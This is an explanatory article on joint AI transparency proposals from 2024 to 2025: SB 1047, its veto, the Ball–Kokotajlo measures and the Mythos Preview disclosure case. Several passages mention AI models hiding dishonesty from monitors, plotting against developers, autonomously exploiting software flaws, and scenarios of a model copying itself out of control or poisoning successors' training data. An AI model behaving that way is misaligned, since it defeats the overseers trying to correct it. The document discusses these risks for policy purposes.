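# Joint Transparency Proposals by AI Safety Advocates and Deregulation-Minded Analysts, 2024 to 2025

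## The dispute over California's SB 1047 and the two camps it left

Between October 2024 and the end of 2025, people who disagreed about how far governments should regulate artificial intelligence published a series of proposals, some jointly, to make the largest AI companies disclose what they are building and how they manage its dangers. Most contributors came from two groups. AI safety advocates argue for policy chiefly because they believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Deregulation-minded analysts start from a presumption against new AI regulation and prefer markets, existing law and narrow rules. In 2024 the two groups fought over a California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29. Several measures in the later proposals come from parts of the bill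 that people on both sides thought worth keeping.

### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act in February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. Only some of them were concerned mainly with catastrophic risk. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter's account, Economic Security California Action contributed the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who cannot afford their own.

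The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It identified them by a compute threshold, a legal cut-off in the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Until 2027, a "covered model" was one whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation counts by regulation.

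The duties all referred to "critical harm", which the bill defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; and other harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere.

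SB 1047 required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records from which a third party could repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's control, not copies that other people had downloaded.

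Liability under SB 1047 depended on a duty of reasonable care. To judge whether a company had met that duty, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a training run with $200 million in compute costs, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. Damages and injunctions were also available. In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) agreed that the core of the bill amounted to a statutory form of negligence, which the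 state could enforce even if no one had been harmed.

The bill's other provisions would mostly have produced information. Starting in 2026, a developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance and publish a redacted report. It would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior). The bill would have protected employees from retaliation for taking concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even about a model below the threshold and even if their employer had broken no law. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations.

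Much of the dispute concerned earlier drafts. Dean Ball attacked the bill in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published the week Wiener introduced it. Ball, who later that year was a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, went on to write or co-write most of the proposals that followed the veto. The draft he criticized required developers to "reasonably exclude" the possibility of a hazardous capability before training, under penalty of perjury. It also covered smaller models that performed as well as the largest. The legislature later dropped the criminal penalty and the performance test, and replaced a stricter standard of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) recorded that some advocates thought the result too weak. The old objections persisted after the text changed. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations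 of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed opponents' claims that the bill's wording did not support, including some about perjury and the "kill switch".

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models by size rather than use. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, so a law limited to the most expensive models would give the public a "false sense of security". The law would also apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system was deployed in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

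Rozenshtein found this puzzling, because if a law misses dangerous small models, that is a reason to regulate more models, which conflicts with a plea for innovation. Ball agreed that the message contained contradictions but defended the point about thresholds. OpenAI had released its o1 models that same month. They improved by using more computation on each answer, and they led the benchmarks although their training apparently fell below the bill's threshold. This is evidence against training compute as a lasting measure of danger, though the bill let a state agency revise the threshold.

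Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he allowed that a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did nothing. He also convened a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047. The group's report led to the narrower SB 53 in 2025. Other explanations of the veto are guesses about motive. For example, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, attributed the veto to industry pressure.

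### The argument against acting first

Free-market critics objected that the state should not regulate models before anyone had shown what harm they do. In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Because the motor's maker cannot know which, he argued, it makes more sense to regulate the blender. R Street Institute's *California rejects AI regulatory extremism* similarly argued that regulation should address what systems do in the world rather than their underlying capabilities. The trade association NetChoice complained that a law about "hypothetical risks" would require developers to foresee the distant future.

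The motor analogy proves less than Ng wanted, because he argued that no provider can guarantee that nobody will misuse its technology, while the final bill required only reasonable care. Ball's objection was harder to answer. He said on the Lawfare podcast that models were advancing so fast that it was very hard to know what reasonable care meant in practice, and that nobody knew what it would mean for a model to have "materially enabled" a disaster. Kevin Frazier, a law professor on the same podcast, added that nobody knew which tests would give developers the information they needed to judge the risk. A developer facing that uncertainty might decline to publish a model's weights, since it can neither monitor nor recall the copies, and open models would suffer most. Li shared this worry on behalf of academic researchers.

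The critics disagreed about the alternative. Ng wanted legislators to regulate applications. Ball thought that a separate set of AI rules for dentistry, construction and plumbing would do more harm than the problems it was meant to solve. He would start from existing law and amend it only where experience exposed a gap, as it had with malicious deepfakes. Many of the bill's opponents did not favor deregulation. Those in Kohler's account include Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, who wanted attention to "demonstrable" harms such as discrimination and job losses, and OpenAI, which argued that the federal government should handle national security risks.

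### The argument against waiting

AI safety advocates replied that for this class of risk, proof may come too late to be useful. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes a later statement of the dilemma from the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The report acknowledges that measures based on thin evidence may turn out useless, but says that if capabilities jump suddenly, waiting for better evidence could "make mitigation impossible". Kohler reports that Bengio raised a specific case of this problem in 2024, arguing that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the harm can be irreversible and terms of service will not undo it.

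Some of the people making this case worked in the industry. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported a September 9 statement signed by Jan Leike, a former safety lead at OpenAI, and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI, among others. The signatories said that the most powerful models might soon widen access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test their models for such abilities. Anthropic, a frontier developer the bill would have regulated, expected serious misuse in perhaps one to three years and gave the amended bill measured support.

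Supporters also argued that the bill asked for little. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum" and pointed out that it set up no licensing regime. Bengio (2024), answering Li in Fortune, called it a light-touch first step.

The two camps disagreed less about the value of precaution in general than about how soon AI would become dangerous. Someone who expects models to be able to help build weapons within three years will accept rough rules now, while someone who thinks the danger remote will see only the burden on research and open software. Ball attributed the dispute to the two sides' different expectations of AI's future capabilities. Kohler adds that they also disagreed about whether Congress would act in time and whether rules against misuse would work better.

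### Why disclosure remained

Neither camp had good information about where AI capabilities were heading. On the podcast, which Lawfare published five days after the veto, Ball called for "transparency and insight" ahead of pre-emptive regulation, because outsiders knew far less about this than the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He thought legislators could pass some parts of SB 1047 separately, such as audits of safety plans and whistleblower protection, and he mentioned a transparency proposal he was writing with a friend.

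Disclosure rules suited both camps for different reasons. Analysts who wanted law to follow demonstrated harm needed a way to learn that harm was near, and advocates who feared a sudden jump in capabilities needed warning of it. Such rules also let a company build and release what it likes, provided it publishes its tests and plans. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made that argument in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, describing the rules as a request for the information needed to judge whether companies are truthful. For safety advocates, this freedom is also the weakness, since a company can comply by publishing a poor plan. Disclosure still burdens companies, whose lobbyists complained in 2025 of paperwork and exposed trade secrets. A published plan can also serve as evidence in a lawsuit over whether a developer took reasonable care.

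Disclosure also had the advantage that the leading developers already did some of it. Several had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and many releases came with a "system card" or "model card" reporting test results. Senator Wiener's office had said that SB 1047 "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, went further and called it "centrally a transparency bill", which understates its other provisions, since it also prohibited some releases and carried penalties in the tens of millions.

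Voluntary disclosure became less reliable in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests, although it had promised the Biden White House reports on all significant new public releases. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, a backer of AI safety work, reported both cases but acknowledged that the Google one is arguable because the pledge set no deadline. Still, until Google published the information, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Both cases strengthened the argument for making such reports mandatory, which people could accept without agreeing on how dangerous the models were.

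Before the veto, Arnold and Toner (2024), two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had sought common ground between a different pair of camps. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, published on August 27, tried to reconcile AI safety advocates, whom it called "doomers", with "ethicists", who care about present harms such as surveillance and the working conditions of data laborers. It proposed a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure of training data and internal test results, third-party audits, more expertise in government and clear rules on liability. Some of these measures reappeared in the later proposals, but the political task was different because both of Arnold and Toner's camps already wanted regulation and their opponent was the technology lobby. Those camps could unite around liability, which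 was one of the reasons deregulation-minded critics had opposed SB 1047.

### Three kinds of agreement

After the veto, agreement between AI safety advocates and deregulation-minded analysts took several forms, including co-authored proposals and offers from one side. People from both camps signed the co-authored proposals, so every measure had to be acceptable to both. Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects very powerful AI soon, published one in October 2024. In an offer, one side writes the whole bargain, and only the other camp's response can show whether it was acceptable. Ball made such an offer in 2025 with a draft federal statute that would displace state AI laws in exchange for disclosure duties.

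Ball and the sponsors of SB 53 held parallel positions in 2025, meaning that they came to support the same bill separately, without bargaining or making concessions. Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill out of concern about catastrophe. Ball told Transformer that September that he doubted mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make the average American trust AI companies any more, but he added that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

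## The Ball and Kokotajlo proposal of October 2024

The friend Dean Ball was writing a transparency proposal with was evidently Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047. Their Time op-ed, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), came out on October 15, sixteen days after the veto. It proposed four measures that a legislature could enact or that companies could adopt voluntarily. Ball and Kokotajlo explained and defended the measures at length in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that its host, Nathan Labenz, recorded shortly before the November 2024 election.

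Kokotajlo had spent about two years at OpenAI, working mostly on forecasting and on how the company should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He left in April 2024 because he had lost hope that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly. He then refused to sign exit papers that contained a secret promise not to disparage the company, although OpenAI could have taken back his vested shares, which Labenz understood to be worth millions of dollars. After the press reported this, OpenAI changed its policy and he kept the shares. By October he was running the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

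Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that they "disagree still" about the merits of SB 1047, but that in private conversation they had found wide agreement about the state of AI. Ball's comments in the interview suggest how they came to agree. He had read "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo's 2021 year-by-year forecast, and thought its account of 2024 was right in many details, so he said he could not easily dismiss Kokotajlo's forecasts of catastrophe. Ball's views had also changed. In August 2024 he thought that very capable AI was probably near but did not trust the hunch enough to base policy on it. OpenAI's o1 and an Anthropic model that could operate a computer, both released that autumn, made him confident enough to do so.

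Ball and Kokotajlo also both feared a concentration of power. Kokotajlo expected a few people in a merged corporate and government project to control the most capable systems. He argued that if those systems reliably obeyed, that control would be more complete than any dictator's control of an army. Ball disputed some of the specifics but agreed with the direction. He worried about a future in which a few powerful institutions have superintelligence and ordinary people do not, which is why he had fought for open models. Kokotajlo, once firmly opposed to open-sourcing AGI, said he had warmed to the idea for the same reason.

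### The argument

Ball and Kokotajlo start from uncertainty about where AI is going. Forecasts for the next decade range from an effect like that of word processing, to one like that of the internet, to machines more capable than people. Companies train neural networks rather than program them, so surprises are possible and "perhaps even likely". Readers can accept this premise whether their own forecast is alarming or calm.

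Ball and Kokotajlo then claim that very few people have the knowledge that does exist about frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta do more and more of the leading research and, unlike in the past, rarely publish it. All four have said that society should set AI policy by democratic deliberation. But Ball and Kokotajlo argue that deliberation is "simply impossible" if the public and even many experts do not know what the companies are building. Legislators might pass harmful laws out of ignorance, or fail to act when they should. In the worst case, a company builds a system of world-changing power and only its staff and a few senior officials know. Ball and Kokotajlo call that imbalance of power incompatible with a republic. They conclude that disclosure should come first, because it has fewer downsides than other regulation and more people are likely to support it.

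"Impossible" is too strong, since Californians had just argued about SB 1047 for months using published research, released models and the companies' own test reports. But the premises do establish that outsiders learn of a new capability when the company chooses to tell them, which is enough to support the conclusion. The claim about downsides is more doubtful, because rivals who hear that a capability exists also learn that they can reach it. Ball said he did not want everything inside OpenAI to become public, because the companies' intellectual property matters to national security and economic competition, and because forced openness would spoil their incentives. The measures therefore mostly require companies to disclose what they have built and let them keep their methods secret.

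Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about what should follow. Ball thought it was almost impossible to write good rules for the next few years, but that government could shape the information that companies, employees and legislators act on. He expected the companies largely to govern themselves in the meantime. His position fits his later remark to the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". Kokotajlo wanted to move decisions about frontier AI from the companies to the government and the public, and he valued transparency partly because it would make later, heavier regulation more competent.

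Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Ball leaned toward thinking that companies can manage it by fixing faults as they appear. Kokotajlo compared the present to SpaceX's test flights, where engineers clear the area, let the rocket blow up and learn from it. He said that around the level of AGI, developers will need the standards of a crewed launch, because a system that is plotting against them may not give them a second try. Ball did not claim to know who was right. He said that only the companies could investigate the question rigorously, and that even with good intentions they had an incentive to assume the answer that suited them. By that reasoning, even someone who trusts the companies has grounds for requiring them to publish.

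### Notice of a new capability

Under the first measure, a frontier developer would tell the public when it first observes that it has reached a "novel and major capability", as measured by its own safety framework. It would not have to explain how it reached that capability. It could report through the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, which could withhold the company's name. On the podcast, Ball added that the government should receive the notice too, and that each developer would have to publish a safety framework, which most but not all had done. He gave the example of Anthropic, whose framework at the time ranked models by "AI Safety Level". The company would give notice the first time it was convinced that a model had moved from level 2 to level 3.

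The Ball and Kokotajlo proposal was new in its timing. Sixteen companies had already accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, a 2025 paper, quotes these commitments, under which the companies agreed to assess risks during training "as appropriate" and to be publicly transparent about how they did so, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company could therefore decide when to disclose information. The notice that Ball and Kokotajlo proposed would be due when a particular event occurred, which might be months before a release or without any release.

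But the developer would define that event. A company with vague or very high thresholds would seldom have anything to report, while one with careful thresholds would report often and look more dangerous. The frameworks in place in 2025 drew criticism. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rates the companies' safety work, told Transformer that he considered most of the published frameworks "inadequate, barely better than nothing". Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy expected companies to end up breaking theirs, at least in spirit, if AI became very dangerous within a few years. Ball's partial answer was that outsiders could read a published framework and criticize its thresholds, and that a company that departed from its plan would have to update it or explain why. This deals with developers that quietly ignore their frameworks, but not with those that follow weak ones.

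Anonymity is also hard to preserve when the op-ed names only four leading companies. Each has its own terms for its thresholds, so a notice that some laboratory had reached "AI Safety Level 3" would identify Anthropic. If the institute removed such terms, readers would learn less about what had happened. Journalists could also ask each company and see which one declined to comment. Neither author returned to this problem in the interview. The weakness is tolerable because the public benefits from the notice even if it can guess the sender, but a company that counts on staying anonymous would be unwise to volunteer.

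### Model specs and safety cases

The second measure concerns the model spec, a document stating how a developer intends its model to behave and which instructions take priority. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted every frontier developer to write and publish one, whether through regulation, voluntary commitments or industry standards. They set no deadline and did not mention redactions. OpenAI had already published a spec, and Anthropic had published both the "constitution" it trains its models on and the standing instructions it gives its Claude assistant.

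Ball and Kokotajlo gave three reasons for companies to publish the document describing the goals they train into their models. Users could tell whether odd behavior was intended, and researchers could collect and study the unintended cases. More readers would find mistakes in the document sooner, as happens with open-source code. The reason they considered most important was that people have a democratic right to know the goals of systems that the economy and government will come to depend on. Kokotajlo said on the podcast that he was worried by the chain of command in OpenAI's spec, in which the company's instructions outrank those of businesses that build on its models, which in turn outrank the user's. Neither law nor industry custom required a company to reveal its own instructions. He thought the results had been comic so far, citing the Gemini image generator, whose hidden instructions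 led it to draw racially diverse Nazis. But he said hidden instructions would be terrifying in an AGI that everyone consulted and whose agenda only a few people knew.

Labenz asked what would stop a company from avoiding the duty by announcing that it had no constitution and simply trained its model to please users, which it could call more democratic. Ball conceded that almost any rule makes its target worse in some way. He doubted that companies would do this, however, because their methods for making a model behave are central to the product and they would not redesign them to avoid publishing a document. Kokotajlo agreed about current systems but expected a conflict later. He imagined that researchers find a way to keep a model's written reasoning faithful to its actual computation, so that they can monitor it, but that the safe version needs three times the computing power. A company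 in a race would then have a strong reason to choose the version that needed less, and a spec that described only how the model should behave would not reveal the choice.

The third measure would require developers to publish safety cases, which are arguments that a system will follow its intended principles or at least will not cause a catastrophe. The cases would cover models not yet released. They would not need a regulator's approval, and developers could redact sensitive material from the public version. Publication was meant to let scientists and others evaluate the arguments and send developers their criticism.

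In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case has to meet strict standards. Kokotajlo said that people online had accused him of "safety washing" for applying the term to something looser. He answered that he wanted a norm under which companies explain themselves at all. For GPT-4, he said, one paragraph would be enough, explaining that the model was too limited to take over anything. As models improved, the public would ask harder questions, the company's press office would pass them to the researchers, and the document would grow to many pages of experiments. Ball had a slightly different conception, in which the safety framework is the company's general plan and the safety case is its argument that a specific model complies with that plan.

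In the interview, Kokotajlo said that OpenAI had no official technical plan for aligning AGI. The nearest thing to one, he said, was a short appendix to a late-2023 paper on whether a strong model can learn good behavior from a weaker supervisor, and almost everyone he had asked expected that plan to fail. Labenz could object to the idea only because OpenAI had published it. He remembered from the paper that the best results came when the strong model was freer to override its supervisor, and he pointed out that humans would be the weak supervisor. Kokotajlo was more optimistic about the method than Labenz but did not expect it to work either.

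Redaction threatens this benefit. If nobody approves a safety case, it is useful only to the extent that readers can check it, and a developer could remove the experiments and publish only the conclusion. Ball and Kokotajlo set no limit on what a company may remove and named nobody to review the redactions. Kokotajlo was relying on public demand to raise the standard, but the public cannot easily demand evidence it does not know exists.

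### Whistleblower protection

Only employees would know whether a published document was honest, so the first three measures depend heavily on the fourth, whistleblower protection. Ball called it essential in a system without government audits or investigations. For the legal text, he and Kokotajlo pointed to the final version of SB 1047, judging its protections for employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks "reasonably close to the ideal". On the podcast they agreed that employees should report privately to an agency such as the Justice Department or the AI Safety Institute. Employees often cannot prove a claim without revealing trade secrets, so the protection would not cover publishing them.

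Kokotajlo had two kinds of report in mind. The first concerns broken promises. He said that OpenAI had once released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own review procedure and told nobody. No one was harmed, but he wanted a way to catch such cases. The second concerns judgment calls. For example, a company might find that a model it relies on for research is sometimes dishonest, and someone might propose penalizing the dishonest answers in training until the monitors find no more. That might make the model honest, or it might teach the model to hide its dishonesty better. Kokotajlo did not want a few people with large conflicts of interest to decide this alone, and he favored an anonymous hotline to government experts.

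Labenz objected that a company willing to take risks could push out likely whistleblowers in advance, which he thought might already be happening. Ball replied that he was making a statistical bet that, of the perhaps 250 people who really matter at these companies, some are both honest and too valuable to lose. Kokotajlo accepted that everyone who would speak up might leave or be kept away from the important decisions, but he still thought whistleblower protection was worth having. Labenz also suggested that companies would tell fewer employees about sensitive work. Ball answered that security concerns were already causing this, and he hoped that published documents would at least bring in outside ideas.

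Ball and Kokotajlo were vague about how much protection they were proposing. In the interview, Ball spoke of protection from lawsuits, and Kokotajlo said that a company could still fire the employee, because many people, like him, cared most about whether speaking up was legal. He probably did not mean to abandon SB 1047's ban on retaliation, since the op-ed endorses the bill's text, but a statute would have to specify whether such firings were allowed.

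### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is a good test of the first measure, although the company had never committed to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that signs during training suggested the model would have very strong general capabilities. This concerned the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before its staff used the model widely. An early version went into internal use on February 24. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an April article on the DeepLearning.AI site, refers to tests "over the past month", which puts much of the testing in March.

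Miraflow, a software vendor and not a strong source, reported on its blog that a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft announcement around March 26. On April 7 Anthropic published the system card and gave access to the model only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. Outsiders got the company's account six weeks after internal use began.

It is less clear when the US government found out. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, wrote that Anthropic had released the model internally "about a month before the US government knew of it". Anthropic's system card confirms the start of internal use and lists government organizations among the external testers, but it doesn't give dates for their testing or for when the company told officials. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments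 faster than regulators can agree* (2026) reported that the company briefed the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Commerce Department and senior officials before the announcement. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company had briefed the administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). If the first briefing came shortly before April 7, the gap was up to six weeks. A month is plausible, but neither Anthropic nor the government has confirmed it.

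Read strictly, measure one would have required nothing on any of these dates, because it calls for notice when a model reaches a new threshold in the developer's own framework. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under its framework for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned behavior and automated research. It concluded that the model did not cross the thresholds for novel weapons or automated research, the latter with less confidence than for any earlier model. It found the known-weapons threshold hard to judge and applied strong safeguards, as it had to comparable models. It said that the misalignment category already applied to some earlier models. Anthropic withheld the model because of its hacking ability, which was not among these categories, and according to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the framework's requirements. In February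 Anthropic had also adopted a new version of the framework that no longer uses "AI Safety Level" for its thresholds, so Ball's example of a trigger no longer existed in that form.

A looser reading, under which any plainly new and major capability counts, gives a different result:

- During training there would have been nothing definite to report, only signs.
- On February 24 the start of internal use would not have triggered a notice either, because the measure depends on what a company observes and not on who uses the model. The event that troubled Kasten would have gone unreported.
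- In March, when testers saw the model exploit unknown flaws by itself, the company would have owed the public a notice that some laboratory had such a model. It could have kept back the flaws, the training method and its own name.
- The leak of March 26 would not have discharged that duty, and neither would the private briefings, since the notice is meant for the public.

A notice in March would have given defenders of computer systems a few more weeks' warning. It might also have encouraged attackers to look for unfixed flaws, and the DeepLearning.AI article reported that 99 percent of those the model had found were still open in April. That risk seems modest, since an attacker without the model would learn only that the flaws existed, but it makes the "lower-downside" description less obviously true of hacking than of most capabilities. A standing duty to notify would also have applied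 whether or not Anthropic and the government were on good terms. Anthropic chose which officials to brief at a time when, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, the Defense Department had moved to cut the company off.

Anthropic came closer to the third measure. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), also published on April 7, argues in detail that the risk of the model acting harmfully on its own was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company assessed separately whether the model would attempt harm and whether monitoring and security would stop it, then applied both judgments to six harmful scenarios, such as the model copying itself out of the company's control or poisoning its successors' training data. It admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it considered harmless at this level of capability but unacceptable for stronger models.

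Anthropic redacted text that might help someone misuse the model, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It promised to show the full version to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. This handles redaction better than the op-ed does, though Anthropic picks the reviewers. Timing was the larger shortfall. Staff had been using the model for six weeks before outsiders could criticize the argument, and by then the system card described problems in the company's safety processes that it had found only after internal use began. The Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called the company's conduct "public-spirited", which is fair about the limited release but hardly covers the weeks before it.

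### What each side gave up and what they left out

Ball accepted that government might require companies to disclose risks that had not yet caused harm, although he had opposed SB 1047 for regulating ahead of the evidence. He also endorsed part of the bill's text. In the interview he said that policy should not depend on his favorable impression of OpenAI, whose leaders he considered "pretty responsible actors".

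Kokotajlo conceded more in the text. The op-ed has none of SB 1047's audits, penalties or limits on release. It also lets companies redact and stay anonymous, and it treats voluntary commitments as an acceptable way to carry out each measure. Ball conceded little on that last point, since a company can drop a voluntary commitment. But Kokotajlo believed he had kept the most important part. He told Labenz that if the government was going to mandate only one thing, it should be this set of transparency measures.

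The op-ed also lacks most of the details a legislator would need. It doesn't define a frontier developer, such as by a compute threshold, so it is unclear whether a fifth company would be covered. It sets no penalties and no deadline beyond "when" a company first observes a capability. It gives no agency enforcement power, although the AI Safety Institute might pass on notices. Ball said on the podcast that a whistleblower would show the government that a company had broken its published plan, and the government could "take it from there". It is hard to see what the government could do without a law against breaking such plans.

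The proposal leaves out audits, although Ball had been open to them just after the veto. Labenz, who thinks the law should require third-party testing, had asked why outsiders should not inspect the training process. Kokotajlo was fully in favor and guessed that Ball was not. "Not necessarily," Ball said. He compared AI to merchant shipping, where private insurers gradually learned to manage risks that no government had planned for. He wanted a similar market of private evaluators and gave METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, as an early example. He thought government auditors would make sure that an AGI never used a slur but miss the danger that it might kill everyone. Kokotajlo replied that he wanted government to do the job only for lack of a better option, and that he would love to see a private market do it. They agreed that someone should check the companies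 but disagreed about who, and leaving that question out made it possible for them to publish together.

Their later positions show how limited the agreement was. In 2026 Kokotajlo's group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 under a plan that included forced transparency (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Ball advised the Trump White House in 2025, and by September 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026), so he worked for a company his own measures would bind. His views had also shifted somewhat. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists him as a signatory of a letter saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. But when President Trump signed an order that year setting up voluntary government tests of frontier models, Ball called it a mistake, because he saw it as the start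 of a licensing system and because the administration was classifying the details.

### Reception

The op-ed drew a limited public response in 2024, and most surviving reactions came from people already worried about advanced AI. Labenz found the recommendations "very compelling" and praised Ball and Kokotajlo for developing concrete proposals from such different starting points, but he doubted that companies would follow the rules in good faith. Ball and Kokotajlo both said they had received complaints online about loose safety cases, which came from people who wanted a stricter standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent supporter of SB 1047, did not comment on the op-ed in his post-election newsletter, but in *AI #91* he called Ball's ideas for federal AI policy "mostly excellent" despite their "usual fundamental disagreements". That suggests the two camps were finding it easier to agree on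 practical questions.

On the deregulation-minded side, the Foundation for American Innovation republished *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) among its own commentary, dated the day after the piece appeared in Time, though this is weak evidence of support. No prominent opponent of SB 1047 seems to have attacked the proposal, but they had little reason to, since no bill was attached to it.

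In 2025 advocates began to cite the op-ed as evidence of consensus. Transformer quoted its line that transparency is "the key to making AI go well" and placed Ball and Kokotajlo in a growing coalition with Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is usually skeptical of AI safety concerns. Ball's White House job made his pairing with Kokotajlo more striking. In the same article, Peter Wildeford repeated the first measure's central idea, that the public should hear about a capability soon after a company notices it. He also pressed the point the op-ed had left out, that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". One reader replied that "we need transparency" was becoming a mantra, and asked how laboratories could share capability tests safely and which kinds of outside audit would work under confidentiality agreements.

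## The Ball and Ramakrishnan paper on regulating companies rather than models

The Time op-ed did not define which companies count as frontier developers. Nine months later, Ball took up that question with Ketan Ramakrishnan, an associate professor at Yale Law School. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a frontier AI law should apply to large AI developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses of them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the paper on July 7, 2025. By then Ball was working in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but he had co-written the paper before he joined, and it did not represent the government's views.

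### Where Ramakrishnan stood

Ramakrishnan is harder to classify than Kokotajlo. In May 2024 he wrote *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* with van der Merwe and Anderljung, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford-based nonprofit. They asked how far lawsuits by injured people could push developers to be careful. They concluded that, if they had to choose, they would probably prefer administrative regulation to tort law, with lawsuits filling the gap until regulation arrived. They also opposed giving AI companies a broad, unconditional shield from liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, objected that they gave lawsuits too small a role.

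The evidence on SB 1047 itself is thinner. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus reports an August 2024 phone call in which Ramakrishnan said that AI developers already had a duty of reasonable care, "just like everyone else", but that the law cannot deter people who do not know it applies to them. So he saw value in the bill's liability rule, though he did not necessarily endorse the bill. On September 24, five days before the veto, he suggested in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", that "command-and-control regulation may be premature" because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he withdraws that judgment, quoting the op-ed and adding that such capabilities "are now emerging".

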